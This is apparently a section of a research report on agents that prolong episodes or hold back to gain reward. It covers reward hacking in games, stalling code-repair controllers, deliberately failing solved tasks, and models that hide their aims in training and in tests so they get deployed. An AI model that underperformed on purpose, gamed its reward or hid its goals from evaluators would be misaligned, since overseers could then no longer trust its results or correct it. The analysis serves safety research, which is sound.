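The models so far can't show whether trained agents hold back, because a learned policy may not be the best one. Behaviour alone is also hard to interpret, since an agent that misses may lack the skill to hit, and one that never finishes may never have learned how. The evidence for pacing is strongest when an agent fails at something it can do and earns more reward by failing. We can use the same test that would settle the ball-tossing arm's case, which is to change the reward for failure and see whether the failures stop. A later section discusses agents that prolong their episodes by resisting shutdown rather than by failing.

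### Dying to replay a level

The case closest to pacing comes from Road Runner, an Atari game in which the player controls a bird chased by a coyote and earns points for eating birdseed and knocking out the coyote. The bird loses a life if it touches the coyote, which is easy to avoid on level 1 by running away. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a "Score Exploit", already noted in earlier research, in which agents learn to get the bird killed at a precise moment on level 1. The bird then repeats part of that level, where the agent earns more than it does on level 2.

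A simplified game with invented numbers shows how this can raise the score. The player has three lives. A stretch of level 1 is worth 1,000 points each time the player completes it, and a beginner scores 200 points per life on level 2. A beginner who never dies on level 1 scores 1,000 points there and 600 on level 2, for a total of 1,600. One who dies twice at the end of the stretch collects those points three times and spends the last life on level 2, for a total of 3,200. If a life on level 2 is worth $x$ points, going straight on scores $1{,}000 + 3x$ and dying twice scores $3{,}000 + x$, so going straight on is better only when $x$ is above 1,000.

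Saunders and colleagues call the exploit a local optimum, and one in which a human player would never get stuck. A *local optimum* is a policy that does better than any slight variation on it, although a very different policy would do better still. In the simplified game, a player who scores 2,000 per life on level 2 earns 7,000 points by going straight on and 5,000 by dying twice. The beginner loses 1,600 points whenever it goes straight on, and it keeps losing points this way until it is five times better at level 2. Dying on level 1 also leaves it only one life per game for practising level 2. The discount factor makes the exploit even harder to escape. Saunders and colleagues trained their Road Runner agents with a factor of 0.99, at which a point 500 steps away counts for less than a hundredth of a point now, so high scores on later levels hardly affect what the agent does on level 1.

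These agents failed at something they could do, since they lost lives they could have kept. But they didn't make the game longer, because each death used up a life. They delayed the move to a level where they earned less, much as the ball-tossing arm misses to delay the end of its run.

The precise timing and the higher score are the best evidence that the deaths weren't accidents, since frequent deaths alone would prove little. In another experiment, Saunders and colleagues penalised the agent more for each death on level 1 than it could earn in a whole episode. Dying could no longer raise its score, yet at random times the agent still got stuck with a policy that killed it quickly. Agents with the penalty died far less often than agents without it. However, the researchers say that the agents without it never became good enough to learn to avoid the coyote, so the difference doesn't show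 that the exploit itself responds to the reward for dying. Saunders and colleagues write that the agent kills itself "intentionally", which fits if the word means that its policy produces well-timed deaths that raise its score. It remains unknown whether a trained agent would stop dying if level 2 suddenly gave more reward.

### Agents that never finish

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners and never finished the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle there, knocking over three targets and timing its circuit to reach them just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, and more than any boat could score by completing the course normally.

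*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the points for hitting targets as a *shaping reward*, an extra reward that designers add to guide an agent towards a goal. According to OpenAI, the points were the game's own score, and the researchers had assumed that a high score would reflect a well-run race. Their mistake was therefore choosing the score as the objective.

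The boat looped, as Kostrikov and colleagues' imitator did in the three-state task. Its timing shows that it could hit the targets well, but not whether it could have finished the race, so there is no evidence that it lowered its success rate on purpose. OpenAI's account gives no episode lengths, so we can't tell whether circling earned more points per second or only made the race last longer.

A student project from 2026 produced a clearer case, in which the agents had first learned to do the task. The students trained a small neural network, the controller, to steer a language model that repairs faulty Python programs. The language model stayed fixed. On each step the controller chose one of eight actions, such as asking for an edit, running the tests or stopping. An episode ended when the controller stopped or after 20 steps.

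The students compared three rewards, each of which gave one point for stopping with a program that passed the tests. The first gave nothing else. The second subtracted a penalty at the end for computation and test runs. The third added small rewards and penalties along the way, including 0.02 for the first test run after each edit, 0.05 for each test that no longer failed and 0.10 for writing a test that exposed a bug. The table gives the results, with success measured on 29 problems that the controllers had not trained on.

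| Reward | "Stop" as a share of actions | Mean episode length | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final result only | 15% | 6.4 steps | 74% |
| Final result minus costs | 19% | 5.2 steps | 78% |
| Final result plus step rewards | 4% | 14.5 steps | 0% |

With step rewards, the controllers ran the tests on 31 per cent of steps, against 8 per cent for those penalised for computation. After about nine of 62 rounds of updates, four of the five controllers with step rewards solved 80 to 90 per cent of a ten-problem sample. By about round 29 all five had fallen to zero, where they remained. They failed even though the students had already closed a loophole in an earlier version of the reward, which had rewarded every test run after an edit.

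The stalling controllers didn't maximise total reward either, because they delayed stopping but didn't learn to stop on the last permitted step. Stopping on that step with a repaired program earns one point, while each bonus for another action earns a tenth of that or less. The best policy would therefore repair the program, collect bonuses while steps remained and stop on step 20. The controller's input included the number of steps taken, so it had the information to do this.

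The exact zero is probably partly a result of how the students evaluated the controller. In training, the controller sampled each action according to its probability. If 4 per cent of actions were stops and episodes averaged 14.5 steps, nearly 60 per cent of training episodes ended with a stop, although the students write that most ran to the limit. In the evaluation, the controller apparently always took its most probable action. A controller whose most probable action is to run the tests again would never stop, even if it had stopped fairly often in training.

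In this case the agents delayed the end, and their success rate fell below a level they had already reached. The step rewards caused the change, since the same kind of controller behaved differently under the other two rewards. But the students retrained the controller for each reward and didn't test whether a trained controller would adjust to a new one. With only about 7,000 parameters, the network may just have learned to repeat actions that had been rewarded. The students stress that they tested one set of step rewards in one small setting. Even their best controller did no better than the language model alone, which solved 79 per cent of the problems in a single attempt.

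*Reward Shaping*, a 2026 blog post about a hobby project, gives a weaker illustration. It describes an agent that plays the card game Slay the Spire 2, in which enemies attack when the player ends a turn. One version of the agent lost reward whenever it lost health. It put off ending its turns by playing useless cards, and fights that should take five or six turns ran past 40. It won 40 to 50 per cent of its fights. The next version got a bonus for winning and lost 0.01 reward per turn, and it won 70 to 85 per cent of its fights in four to eight turns.

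The author attributes the stalling to the agent minimising the health it lost per step rather than per fight. But an agent that adds up its reward over a fight already counts all the damage, however many steps the fight lasts. Stalling would help only if the agent discounted later losses or the fight ended before those losses arrived. The bonus and the charge were also introduced together, so the charge may not be the only reason the fights got shorter.

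### When only the final answer counts

A language model in training controls when its episode ends. It writes its response in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) analyses the common case in which a correct final answer earns one point and nothing else earns reward. Without discounting, the model's expected total reward equals its chance of answering correctly within the length limit.

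According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, almost all training software for language models uses a discount factor of 1. With that setting, an extra token that doesn't affect the chance of a correct answer doesn't change the expected reward. Long responses can therefore persist without any incentive to prolong the episode, so this kind of padding doesn't count as pacing.

The same survey describes several training methods that control response length. ThinkPrune gives no reward to responses over a token limit, and it lowers that limit over successive rounds of training. DAPO deducts more reward the further a response runs past a threshold. LEASH raises its penalty when responses are longer than a target and lowers it when they are shorter. LCPO trains the model to keep to a budget stated in the prompt.

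A hard token limit affects the reward only when the model reaches it. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, a correct answer earns the same reward at 300 tokens as at 999, but if a problem needs 1,500 tokens of reasoning, the model earns nothing unless a shorter guess happens to be right. Agents that work for hours face a similar limit during training. The tasks in *KLong* (2026) can take more than 12 hours, so training stops each run at a timeout and raises the timeout in stages. Another model scores the code the agent has produced, so an agent that works slowly loses reward without making the run any longer.

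Discounting reaches every response, including the short ones. Let $p$ be the chance of a correct answer and $L$ the average length of the correct responses. Ayoub and colleagues show that, for a discount factor close to 1, the expected discounted reward is approximately

$$p\,\bigl(1-(1-\gamma)(L-1)\bigr).$$

When $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, the more accurate policy is better, and length only separates policies that are equally accurate. A lower $\gamma$ can reverse the ranking. Suppose one model is right 80 per cent of the time and always uses 1,000 tokens, while another is right 78 per cent of the time and uses 300. At $\gamma = 0.99999$ the long answers are worth 0.792 and the short ones 0.778. At $\gamma = 0.9999$ the long answers are worth 0.724 and the short ones 0.757, so the less accurate model ranks higher.

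Ayoub and colleagues tested discounting on models they trained to solve maths problems. They discounted only the reasoning, not the formatting or the final answer. Discounting the whole response lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school problems, by between half a percentage point and one percentage point, because the models sometimes left out formatting that the checker required or dropped zeros from long numbers. The table shows some of the results, with accuracy in per cent.

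| Model and test | Accuracy, no discount | Accuracy, discount | Tokens, no discount | Tokens, discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.06 | 91.07 | 218 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.80 | 64.55 | 491 | 385 |
| Phi-4, Olympiad problems | 36.91 | 35.67 | 1,060 | 708 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.00 | 19.33 | 1,264 | 800 |

The responses became 22 to 37 per cent shorter in these four cases, with little loss of accuracy. The seemingly large gain on AIME 2025 amounts to one or two more correct answers, because that contest has only 30 problems. Among the discounted models that matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training, Ayoub and colleagues reported the one with the shortest responses. The results therefore show what a well-chosen discount can do. When the researchers varied the discount for a smaller model, stronger discounting shortened responses but could reduce accuracy.

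Even the strongest discount in that comparison took only 0.00005 per cent off the reward for each token, or about 0.03 per cent over a 600-token response. Such a small difference probably matters because the training method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), compares several responses to the same question and scales their rewards by how much those rewards vary. If every response in a group is correct, the rewards differ mainly because of length, and the scaling magnifies that difference.

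Strong pressure towards short answers can also damage a model. Ayoub and colleagues warn that if a model changes too quickly under discounting, it may learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. To prevent this, they penalise the model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself.

They treat a small penalty per token as equivalent to discounting, but the two can favour different choices when a correct answer is unlikely. Suppose the model has a 10 per cent chance of a correct answer if it reasons for another 1,000 tokens, and no chance otherwise. A penalty of 0.0002 per token would subtract 0.2 points for an expected gain of 0.1, so the model should give up at once. Discounting shrinks the expected gain but can't make it negative, so the model should keep trying.

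*Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes a model for long multi-step tasks and an efficiency reward that is higher for runs with fewer steps, compared only with runs that have the same accuracy reward. A quick failure therefore earns no efficiency reward for being shorter than a slow success. Among failed runs, however, the quickest still earns the most, so an agent has some reason to give up early on a task that looks hopeless.

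### When the steps along the way earn reward

Rewarding only the final answer gives a model little guidance on a long task, so designers often add rewards for intermediate steps. These bring back the incentive to continue. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide to training language models, warns that if an agent earns a point for each field it completes in a web form, it learns to fill in fields repeatedly without ever submitting the form. The guide calls this "looking busy". This is a loop with a positive reward, like the boat's, but the example doesn't show whether the model could have submitted the form.

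A similar problem can arise when a second model scores each step of a response. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* cites Cheng and colleagues' finding that adding up these scores is a main cause of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. Using the lowest score instead of the sum greatly reduces the problem. For example, three steps that score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 add up to 2.3. Adding three steps that only restate the question, each scoring 0.9, raises the sum to 5.0 but leaves the lowest score at 0.6. With the lowest score, an extra step can never help, but very short responses have an advantage because they contain fewer steps that could score badly.

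In *ViStep-RL*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of rewarding progress. Their agents look at images and use tools over many steps, for example to find which of several pictures contains a certain word. A program checks which parts of the task the agent has completed. A *cumulative* reward counts each completed part again on every later step, while an *incremental* reward counts it only once. With five equal parts and a 20-step run, a part completed on step 3 earns 3.6 points under the cumulative reward and 0.2 under the incremental one.

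The cumulative reward can encourage stalling if the final answer ends the run, but not if the run continues. Suppose the agent has completed four of the five parts, only the answer remains, and there are ten steps left. If answering ends the run, an immediate answer earns one point, while waiting until the last step earns 9 × 0.8 + 1 = 8.2. If the run continues, an immediate answer earns ten points, and waiting loses reward. The incremental reward gives 0.2 for the answer in every case.

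Chen and colleagues found that agents with the incremental reward fully completed 16 more tasks out of 500 (3.2 percentage points) than agents with the cumulative reward. This is consistent with the cumulative reward making agents dawdle, but it isn't direct evidence of dawdling, and the gap could partly reflect chance. Agents also can't gain incremental reward by losing a completed part and regaining it. The incremental reward is close to what Krakovna and colleagues call *potential-based* shaping, which rewards changes in a measure of progress and leaves the best policy unchanged.

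Step penalties don't always help. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) found that the built-in penalty for each step in VisualSokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, improved little on ordinary training. The paper recommends giving credit for intermediate steps only when the whole task succeeds.

None of these results involves a language model that had a correct answer and held it back to collect more reward, though one outwardly resembles pacing. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports on training that rewarded only the outcome of a whole multi-turn attempt. On a test called DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331, while the average quality score of individual steps fell by 0.097.

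A model that writes a rough first version and then repairs it using the feedback would produce the same pattern, even if it gained nothing from a longer episode. The trained model might also have lost some of its skill at single steps because training no longer rewarded it. One test would be to tell the model that it has only one turn. If its first attempt improves, the weak early steps depend on expecting more turns. If it doesn't, the model has probably lost the skill.

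## What changes if the agent counts reward beyond the current episode?

The comparison between total reward and reward rate assumed that every episode starts afresh. This is often false in training. Engineers change an agent's tasks based on how well it is doing, so success now can determine which tasks it gets later.

It also becomes unclear what "the run" means. For the ball-tossing arm, it could mean one attempt of three to six tosses, a day's attempts, the whole of training, or its years of work afterwards. The best policy may differ for each. Engineers often stop computing reward once they deploy an agent, so the last meaning matters only if the agent expects someone to keep recording it.

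### A task that disappears once solved

Suppose a model gets 1,000 attempts in training, in 100 rounds of ten. Each attempt is an episode, and a success earns one point. After any round with nine or more successes, the engineers drop the task and replace it with another, because they think the model has nothing left to learn from it. This is the rule of the success-rate monitor, applied to a series of episodes. The model can solve the task every time. (The example and its numbers are worked out here.)

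A model that counts only the current attempt succeeds, since success earns a point and failure earns nothing. It solves the task ten times in the first round, and the engineers then drop the task.

A model that counts reward over all 1,000 attempts can do better by holding back. If it succeeds eight times in each of the first 99 rounds and ten times in the last, it earns 802 points. If it solves the task at once and the next task pays $w$ points per attempt on average, it earns $10 + 990w$, which is more than 802 when $w$ is above 0.8. Solving the task at once can therefore be better even if the next task pays somewhat less than this one, because holding back gives up a fifth of the points in every round but the last.

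If the model can also solve the next task, it should solve the first one and hold back on the second. With $K$ solvable tasks and no reward after them, the best policy is to solve all but one immediately and hold back on the last, which earns $800 + 2K$ points. With 20 tasks, this policy earns 840 points, compared with 200 for solving all of them immediately. The engineers would see 19 tasks solved in one round each and a twentieth stuck at 80 per cent, and might conclude that the model had reached the limit of its skill.

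New tasks are often hard at first and become easier with practice. Suppose the chance of success on the second task starts at 1/300 and rises by 1/300 with each attempt until it reaches 1. Suppose also that the engineers keep this task until the end. The table shows the expected points for a model that counts reward only up to a certain attempt.

| Attempts counted | Solve the first task at once | Hold back until the last counted round |
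|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 110 | 26.8 | 90 |
| 500 | 350.5 | 402 |
| 1,000 | 850.5 | 802 |

Holding back is better if the model counts reward over 20 to 750 attempts, and worse if it counts reward over 760 or more. Lengthening the period over which reward counts can therefore create an incentive to hold back, and lengthening it further can remove that incentive.

Training may not produce the pacing policy even where that policy earns more. GRPO compares several responses to the same question, here the ten attempts in a round. With eight successes and two failures, the average reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each success gets a scaled reward of +0.5 and each failure −2. The update makes deliberate failures less likely, even though they raise the total reward over training. If the model failed every time, GRPO would have no difference to learn from, but the model would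 earn nothing. To pace for reward, it has to produce some successes, which training then reinforces. Researchers have shown that language models can underperform strategically to influence their own training.

### The intuitive and the incentivised episode

In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI models might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The *intuitive episode* is a natural-seeming unit that designers decide to call an episode and reward at its end, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The *incentivised episode* is the period after an action over which training actively punishes the model for failing to optimise. Training does this through *gradients*, the calculated adjustments it makes to the model's parameters.

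If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivised episode can't be longer than six months, because no adjustment to the model can depend on what happens after training ends. It may be much shorter. For example, if each adjustment depends only on the result of one chess game, training doesn't directly punish the model for ignoring the next game.

Carlsmith concludes that training can't directly penalise a model for ignoring consequences that didn't affect the gradients. A model trained to collect gold coins within ten minutes could still learn the goal of collecting as many coins as possible over all time, since both goals may earn the same reward in training. But if the model gives up coins within the ten minutes to get more later, its reward falls and training discourages that behaviour.

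A month-long episode makes a model attend to consequences within the month, but puts no direct pressure on it to value anything a trillion years away. Carlsmith still suspects that longer episodes make longer-term goals somewhat more likely, because the model gets more practice at reasoning about the distant future. He describes part of this suspicion as a hazy intuition.

A designer can't assume that the two kinds of episode are the same. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous action. Cooperating earns half a point less than defecting on the current step but adds a full point to the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −1/2. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, which was meant to make the agent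 count only the current step, where defecting always earns more.

Agents trained by a simple policy-gradient method learned to defect. Many learned to cooperate when the researchers added *population-based training*, which trains many agents in parallel and repeatedly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This selection can favour agents that benefit from their own earlier cooperation, even though each agent's learning rule ignores later reward. Large populations and frequent replacement made cooperation more common.

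Q-learning also led to cooperation about 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs, without any selection between agents. With a discount factor of 0, Q-learning estimates an action's value from the immediate reward that follows it. The agent usually repeats its last action, so it mostly gets 0 for cooperating after cooperating and −1/2 for defecting after defecting. It seldom gets the reward of 1/2 for defecting after cooperating, so it can overestimate the value of cooperating.

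Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if the behaviour would raise performance, and *hidden* if the learner would not learn to act on it. In the dropped-task example, an incentive to hold back is present across attempts, but training on each attempt separately should hide it. Selecting among trained copies of the model could reveal it. Suppose the engineers train 20 copies, offer no task after the first, and keep the copies that earn the most points over all 1,000 attempts. A copy that happened to get eight out of ten each round would earn 800 points, while a copy that solved the task at once would earn 10. If the engineers instead keep the copies that master the most tasks, selection works against holding back. A later section covers methods that confine an agent to its episode.

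A critic of Carlsmith's definition objects that it can't settle what training incentivises. By definition, we know only that consequences after training ends can't affect training. The critic prefers the term "incentivising episode", because the episode provides the incentive but may encourage the model to care about more than the episode. Suppose designers could read a model's goals from its internal workings and rewarded it for valuing the distant future. No gradient would depend on what happened in the distant future, but the designers would clearly be training the model to value it.

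The critic also argues that how reliably two things are connected matters more than how directly they are connected. For example, keeping a number small also keeps its square small, regardless of which one you meant to control. Training can therefore favour long-term goals whenever models with such goals tend to do better within the episode.

Carlsmith accepts that this can happen. A supervisor might, for example, immediately reward a model for decisions that seem likely to raise a company's profit over several years, and the model might come to pursue long-term profit. He still calls this a beyond-episode goal, because the reward depends on the supervisor's prediction and not on the profit. The disagreement is therefore partly about the word "directly". It also matters less for pacing than for goals in general. A model can have a long-term goal and still succeed on every attempt, so training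 does not penalise the goal, whereas holding back loses reward in the attempt where the model does it.

### Would a trained model count reward beyond its episode?

An *on-episode reward-seeker* aims for the reward that will reinforce its current actions. A *beyond-episode reward-seeker* aims for reward over a wider scope, such as the reward of every copy of the model that shares its parameters. An on-episode reward-seeker would solve the task that disappears once solved, while a beyond-episode one might hold back.

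An agent can also count reward over less than an episode. *Fitness-Seekers*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes "return-on-the-action seekers", which optimise for a single action instead of the whole episode. A ball-tossing arm that counted only the reward from the current toss would never miss on purpose.

The timing of reward may also matter. Redwood Research raises the possibility that someone computes and gives the reward long after the episode. If the model in the dropped-task example expected the engineers to later deduct points for deliberate failures, it might solve the task immediately even if it counted every attempt.

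Models may come to seek reward beyond the current episode because of what they learn before reinforcement learning begins. Their training text often refers to an AI as a single entity with one name, and developers may train a consistent character across all copies. A model that then starts to seek reward may count the reward of all its copies as its own. If episodes are isolated, reinforcement learning may do little to change this, because a model that can't affect other episodes does best by maximising reward in the current one, whether or not it counts reward from the others.

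When episodes do affect each other, counting reward beyond the current episode lowers a model's score in that episode. Suppose developers train a model to report, in a separate episode, whether it cheated on a task. A model that seeks reward across episodes might hide the cheating so that other copies can use the same trick, and lose reward for the dishonest report. Copies that work on shared code might neglect their own parts to help each other. The rule that drops solved tasks creates a similar conflict, since failing a few tasks on purpose preserves the chance to earn reward later but lowers the score now.

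These losses might turn the model into an on-episode reward-seeker. The change needed may be small, because both kinds of model aim for reward and differ only in which episodes' reward they count. Training also has many chances to correct a beyond-episode reward-seeker, because such a model can often give up reward now for reward elsewhere. If training favours quick answers, extra reasoning about other episodes may also lower its score.

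Alternatively, the model might learn *goal-guarding*, which means hiding its wider aim by maximising current reward until it expects that training can no longer change it. This requires the model to understand how training works and plan around it, but a reward-seeker already has reason to study how its developers judge it. Developers' tests might also favour such models. An on-episode reward-seeker gains nothing from reaching deployment, so it has no reason to hide bad behaviour in a test unless hiding it raises its score there. A goal-guarding model has reason to hide it whatever the effect on that score, because it gains from being deployed. Developers who discard models that fail tests may therefore end up keeping the ones that hide best.

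These arguments are mostly about what training could produce, and there is little direct evidence of which aims models have. They make on-episode reward-seeking more plausible where episodes interact often, and leave the question more open where episodes are isolated. A goal-guarding model would probably solve the dropped task, as an on-episode reward-seeker would, because deliberate failures would let training change the model. Of the reward-seekers described here, a beyond-episode reward-seeker that doesn't protect its aim is the most likely to hold back openly, and training on each attempt would tend to correct it.

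### Two readings of a planning horizon

Even if it's clear which rewards count, "optimise over the next $H$ steps" can mean two things. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which studies AI systems that can change the preferences of the people they serve, distinguishes them. If $H$ is the *episode length*, the end is fixed and the number of steps left falls as the agent acts. If $H$ is the *planning depth*, the agent plans $H$ steps ahead, takes the first action of the best plan, and then plans $H$ steps ahead again.

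Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that can stay where it is or go. The earlier agent, which earns one point per step and a ten-point bonus for finishing, faces the same choice. If it has 100 steps in total, it finishes on the last one. If it instead plans 100 steps ahead on every step, its best plan is always to finish 99 steps later, so it never finishes. The same happens for any planning depth above 1. At a depth of 1, it finishes immediately, because finishing earns 11 points and continuing earns one.

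The never-ending policy has a reward rate of 1 if the process can continue without limit, while any fixed policy with some chance of finishing at each step has a rate of 0. Replanning therefore gives the higher reward rate here, but the designer never gets a finished task.

In another of the researchers' examples, replanning avoids a harmful choice. A recommendation system can show a user news or clickbait. Clickbait earns more reward at first but lowers later reward because the user loses trust in the recommendations. With a fixed episode length, the best policy shows news until the last step and then clickbait, because the lost trust lowers reward only after the episode ends. This resembles the Hopper robot's dive just before its time limit. A system that keeps replanning at least two steps ahead always shows news, because it never reaches the last step of its plan. If it plans only one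 step ahead, it shows clickbait whenever the user still trusts it.

A behaviour can also be worthwhile at intermediate horizons but not at shorter or longer ones. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, changing a person's preferences earns the most reward only when episodes last 6 to 15 steps. In the dropped task, holding back is likewise best only for a model that counts reward over 20 to 750 attempts.

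The two readings also differ for the dropped task. Suppose the second task again becomes easier with practice, and the model plans 100 attempts ahead at the start of each round. Each time, it plans to hold back for nine rounds and solve the task in the tenth, so it never solves the task. Over 1,000 attempts it earns 800 points, about 50 fewer than if it had solved the task in the first round.

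## How can the incentive to prolong be removed, and at what cost?

The simplest remedy is to stop rewarding the agent for each time step. But a per-step reward often has a purpose, such as teaching a robot to stay upright, and a learned reward may include one that nobody intended. In those cases, the designer has to offset the per-step reward, change how the episode ends, or change how the agent values the episode's length. The models and numbers below are this report's own unless attributed to a named work.

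### Charging for each step

Suppose each step brings a reward $b$ and costs $c$, and a success brings a bonus $R$ and ends the episode. An agent that can succeed at will and finishes on step $k$ earns

$$R - (c-b)\,k.$$

With $b=1$ and $R=10$, a penalty of 1 per step cancels the per-step reward exactly. The agent then earns 10 points whenever it finishes, so it has no reason to wait or hurry. With a penalty of 1.1, it earns 9.9 points by finishing at once and 0 by waiting until step 100.

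A cost that is too large makes quitting the best policy. Suppose the agent can give up at any time and earn nothing more, and that its chance of success is at most $p$ per step. While it keeps trying, it expects to earn $b - c + pR$ on each step, so trying is worthwhile only if

$$c < b + pR.$$

The cost therefore has to lie between $b$ and $b+pR$. If the agent succeeds half the time, any cost between 1 and 6 works. If it succeeds 5 per cent of the time, the upper limit is 1.5, and at 1 per cent it is 1.1. The same cost usually has to apply to tasks of every difficulty. With a cost of 2, the agent attempts the tasks it can do half the time and abandons those it would solve after 20 tries on average.

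Sometimes no single penalty per toss works for every agent. The accurate ball-tossing arm stops missing on purpose only if the penalty is more than two-thirds of a point. A clumsy arm that hits 60 per cent of its tosses at best then loses at least about 0.07 points per toss on average, so if it can switch itself off, it should do so before the first toss. A penalty below 0.6 points keeps the clumsy arm working but still gives the accurate arm a reason to miss.

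An agent may also end an episode in ways the designer never thought of as quitting, such as falling over or opening the wrong door, as in the imitation-learning experiments. Researchers in that field have used learned rewards for the state after the episode ends, or rewards that can be positive or negative, to avoid setting the reward's sign by hand.

### Paying by rate

The designer can train the agent to maximise reward per step instead of choosing a time penalty. The best attainable rate then acts as the penalty for each step. This removes the reason to stall unless resets are long, but it also gives the agent a reason to prefer whichever task gives the most reward for the time it takes.

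Suppose a maintenance robot chooses a job at the start of each episode. Changing a light bulb takes two steps and earns 4 points, while repairing a pump takes 20 steps and earns 24. After either job, the robot needs one step to return to its base. Changing bulbs earns 4 points every three steps, or 1.33 per step, and repairing pumps earns 24 every 21, or 1.14. A robot that maximises its reward rate will therefore never repair a pump.

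Raising the reward for pumps doesn't get both jobs done, because once a pump earns more than 28 points, the robot repairs only pumps. With the original rewards, a robot that maximises total reward per episode also neglects one of the jobs, since it always chooses the pump.

The designer can do better by assigning the jobs. Suppose bulbs and pumps alternate, and the robot can refuse a job by returning to base, which takes one step. Doing both jobs earns 28 points every 24 steps, or 1.17 per step, while refusing every pump earns 4 points every four steps, or 1 per step. The robot now does both, and will keep doing so as long as a pump earns more than 20 points. But if half of all pump repairs fail and a failed repair earns nothing, a pump is worth only 12 points on average, and the robot goes back to refusing them. A designer who rewards the robot by rate therefore has to set the points for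 each task according to how long it takes and how uncertain it is.

An agent can also raise its score without performing better if the designer calculates the rate separately for each episode. Suppose the score at the end of an episode is its points divided by its steps. An arm that hits half its tosses and can stop when it likes can stop after one toss if the first ball goes in, for a score of 1. Otherwise it can keep tossing until its average is close to 0.5. Its mean score is about 0.75, although it still hits only half its tosses. Dividing the total points by the total steps across all episodes avoids this problem.

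### Guiding the agent without paying it to loop

Rewards for intermediate steps can give an agent a reason to loop. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm reported that an agent learning to ride a bicycle towards a goal rode in a loop to collect the added reward repeatedly.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the added reward. They proposed giving each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns an extra

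$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Without discounting, $\gamma = 1$ and the extra reward is simply the change in potential. Around a loop from A to B to C and back to A, it adds up to

$$[\Phi(B)-\Phi(A)] + [\Phi(C)-\Phi(B)] + [\Phi(A)-\Phi(C)] = 0.$$

Each potential is added once and subtracted once, so the agent loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. If the cyclist had lost as much for riding away from the goal as it gained for riding towards it, circling would have earned nothing.

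With discounting, the extra rewards around a loop needn't sum to zero, and an agent can earn extra reward for standing still. Suppose the potential is minus the number of squares to the goal, and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent that stays put five squares away earns $0.9 \times (-5) + 5 = 0.5$ points on every step, which gives a discounted sum of 5 if it stays for ever. If it walks straight to the goal instead, it earns 1.4, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0 points, which also have a discounted sum of 5. The extra reward therefore doesn't affect the choice between idling and walking. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that single steps around a loop can earn a positive extra reward, but from a given starting state the discounted sum is the same for every policy.

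This guarantee depends on how the episode ends. Without discounting, the extra reward over an episode is the potential of the last state minus that of the first, and the agent can affect only the last state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step removes the potential added by the previous step, but no step follows the final state to remove its potential. The designer therefore has to set the potential of every terminal state to zero.

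Potential-based shaping rewards can create an incentive to stall if the potential isn't set to zero when time runs out. Suppose finishing a task earns 10 points, the finish has a potential of zero, and the square next to it has a potential of 20. The agent starts from a square with zero potential and doesn't discount, so each shaping reward equals the change in potential. If it finishes, the shaping rewards cancel and it earns 10. If it waits on the neighbouring square until time runs out, it keeps the 20 points of shaping reward and earns 20. Setting the potential to zero when time runs out takes those 20 points back on the last step, so waiting earns nothing.

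If the time limit only interrupts training, the potential should stay as it is. Shaping lowers the value of each state by exactly its potential, so an algorithm that bootstraps from the shaped value of the last state already subtracts the 20 points. Subtracting them again would undervalue the state.

Some researchers deliberately give up the guarantee that reward shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. To speed up learning, the method in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) does not set terminal potentials to zero, which may change the best policy.

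Ng and colleagues also proved that potential-based rewards are the only extra rewards of this kind that leave the best policy unchanged in every task, apart from rescaling the original reward. Potential-based shaping therefore avoids adding a new incentive to prolong, but it can't remove an existing one. In the task with a point per step and a bonus of ten, waiting until step 100 beats finishing at once by 99 points, and it still does after any such shaping.

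### Fixing the episode from outside

An agent can't gain by prolonging an episode if it has no influence over when the episode ends. In *Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence* (BoMAI), a theoretical design by Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter, a human operator sits with the computer in a sealed room, and the episode ends when the operator leaves. The agent counts only reward from the current episode. Anything it might cause in the outside world would happen too late to bring it reward, so it has no reason to seek influence there.

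The episode boundary excludes reward from after the episode, but it doesn't remove the incentive to prolong the episode, because the operator decides when to leave and the agent can affect that decision. Suppose the operator gives one point for each helpful reply and ten more for the answer they came for, and then leaves. The agent gets the most reward by giving helpful replies for as long as the operator will stay and saving the answer for last. Rewarding only the answer would remove this incentive.

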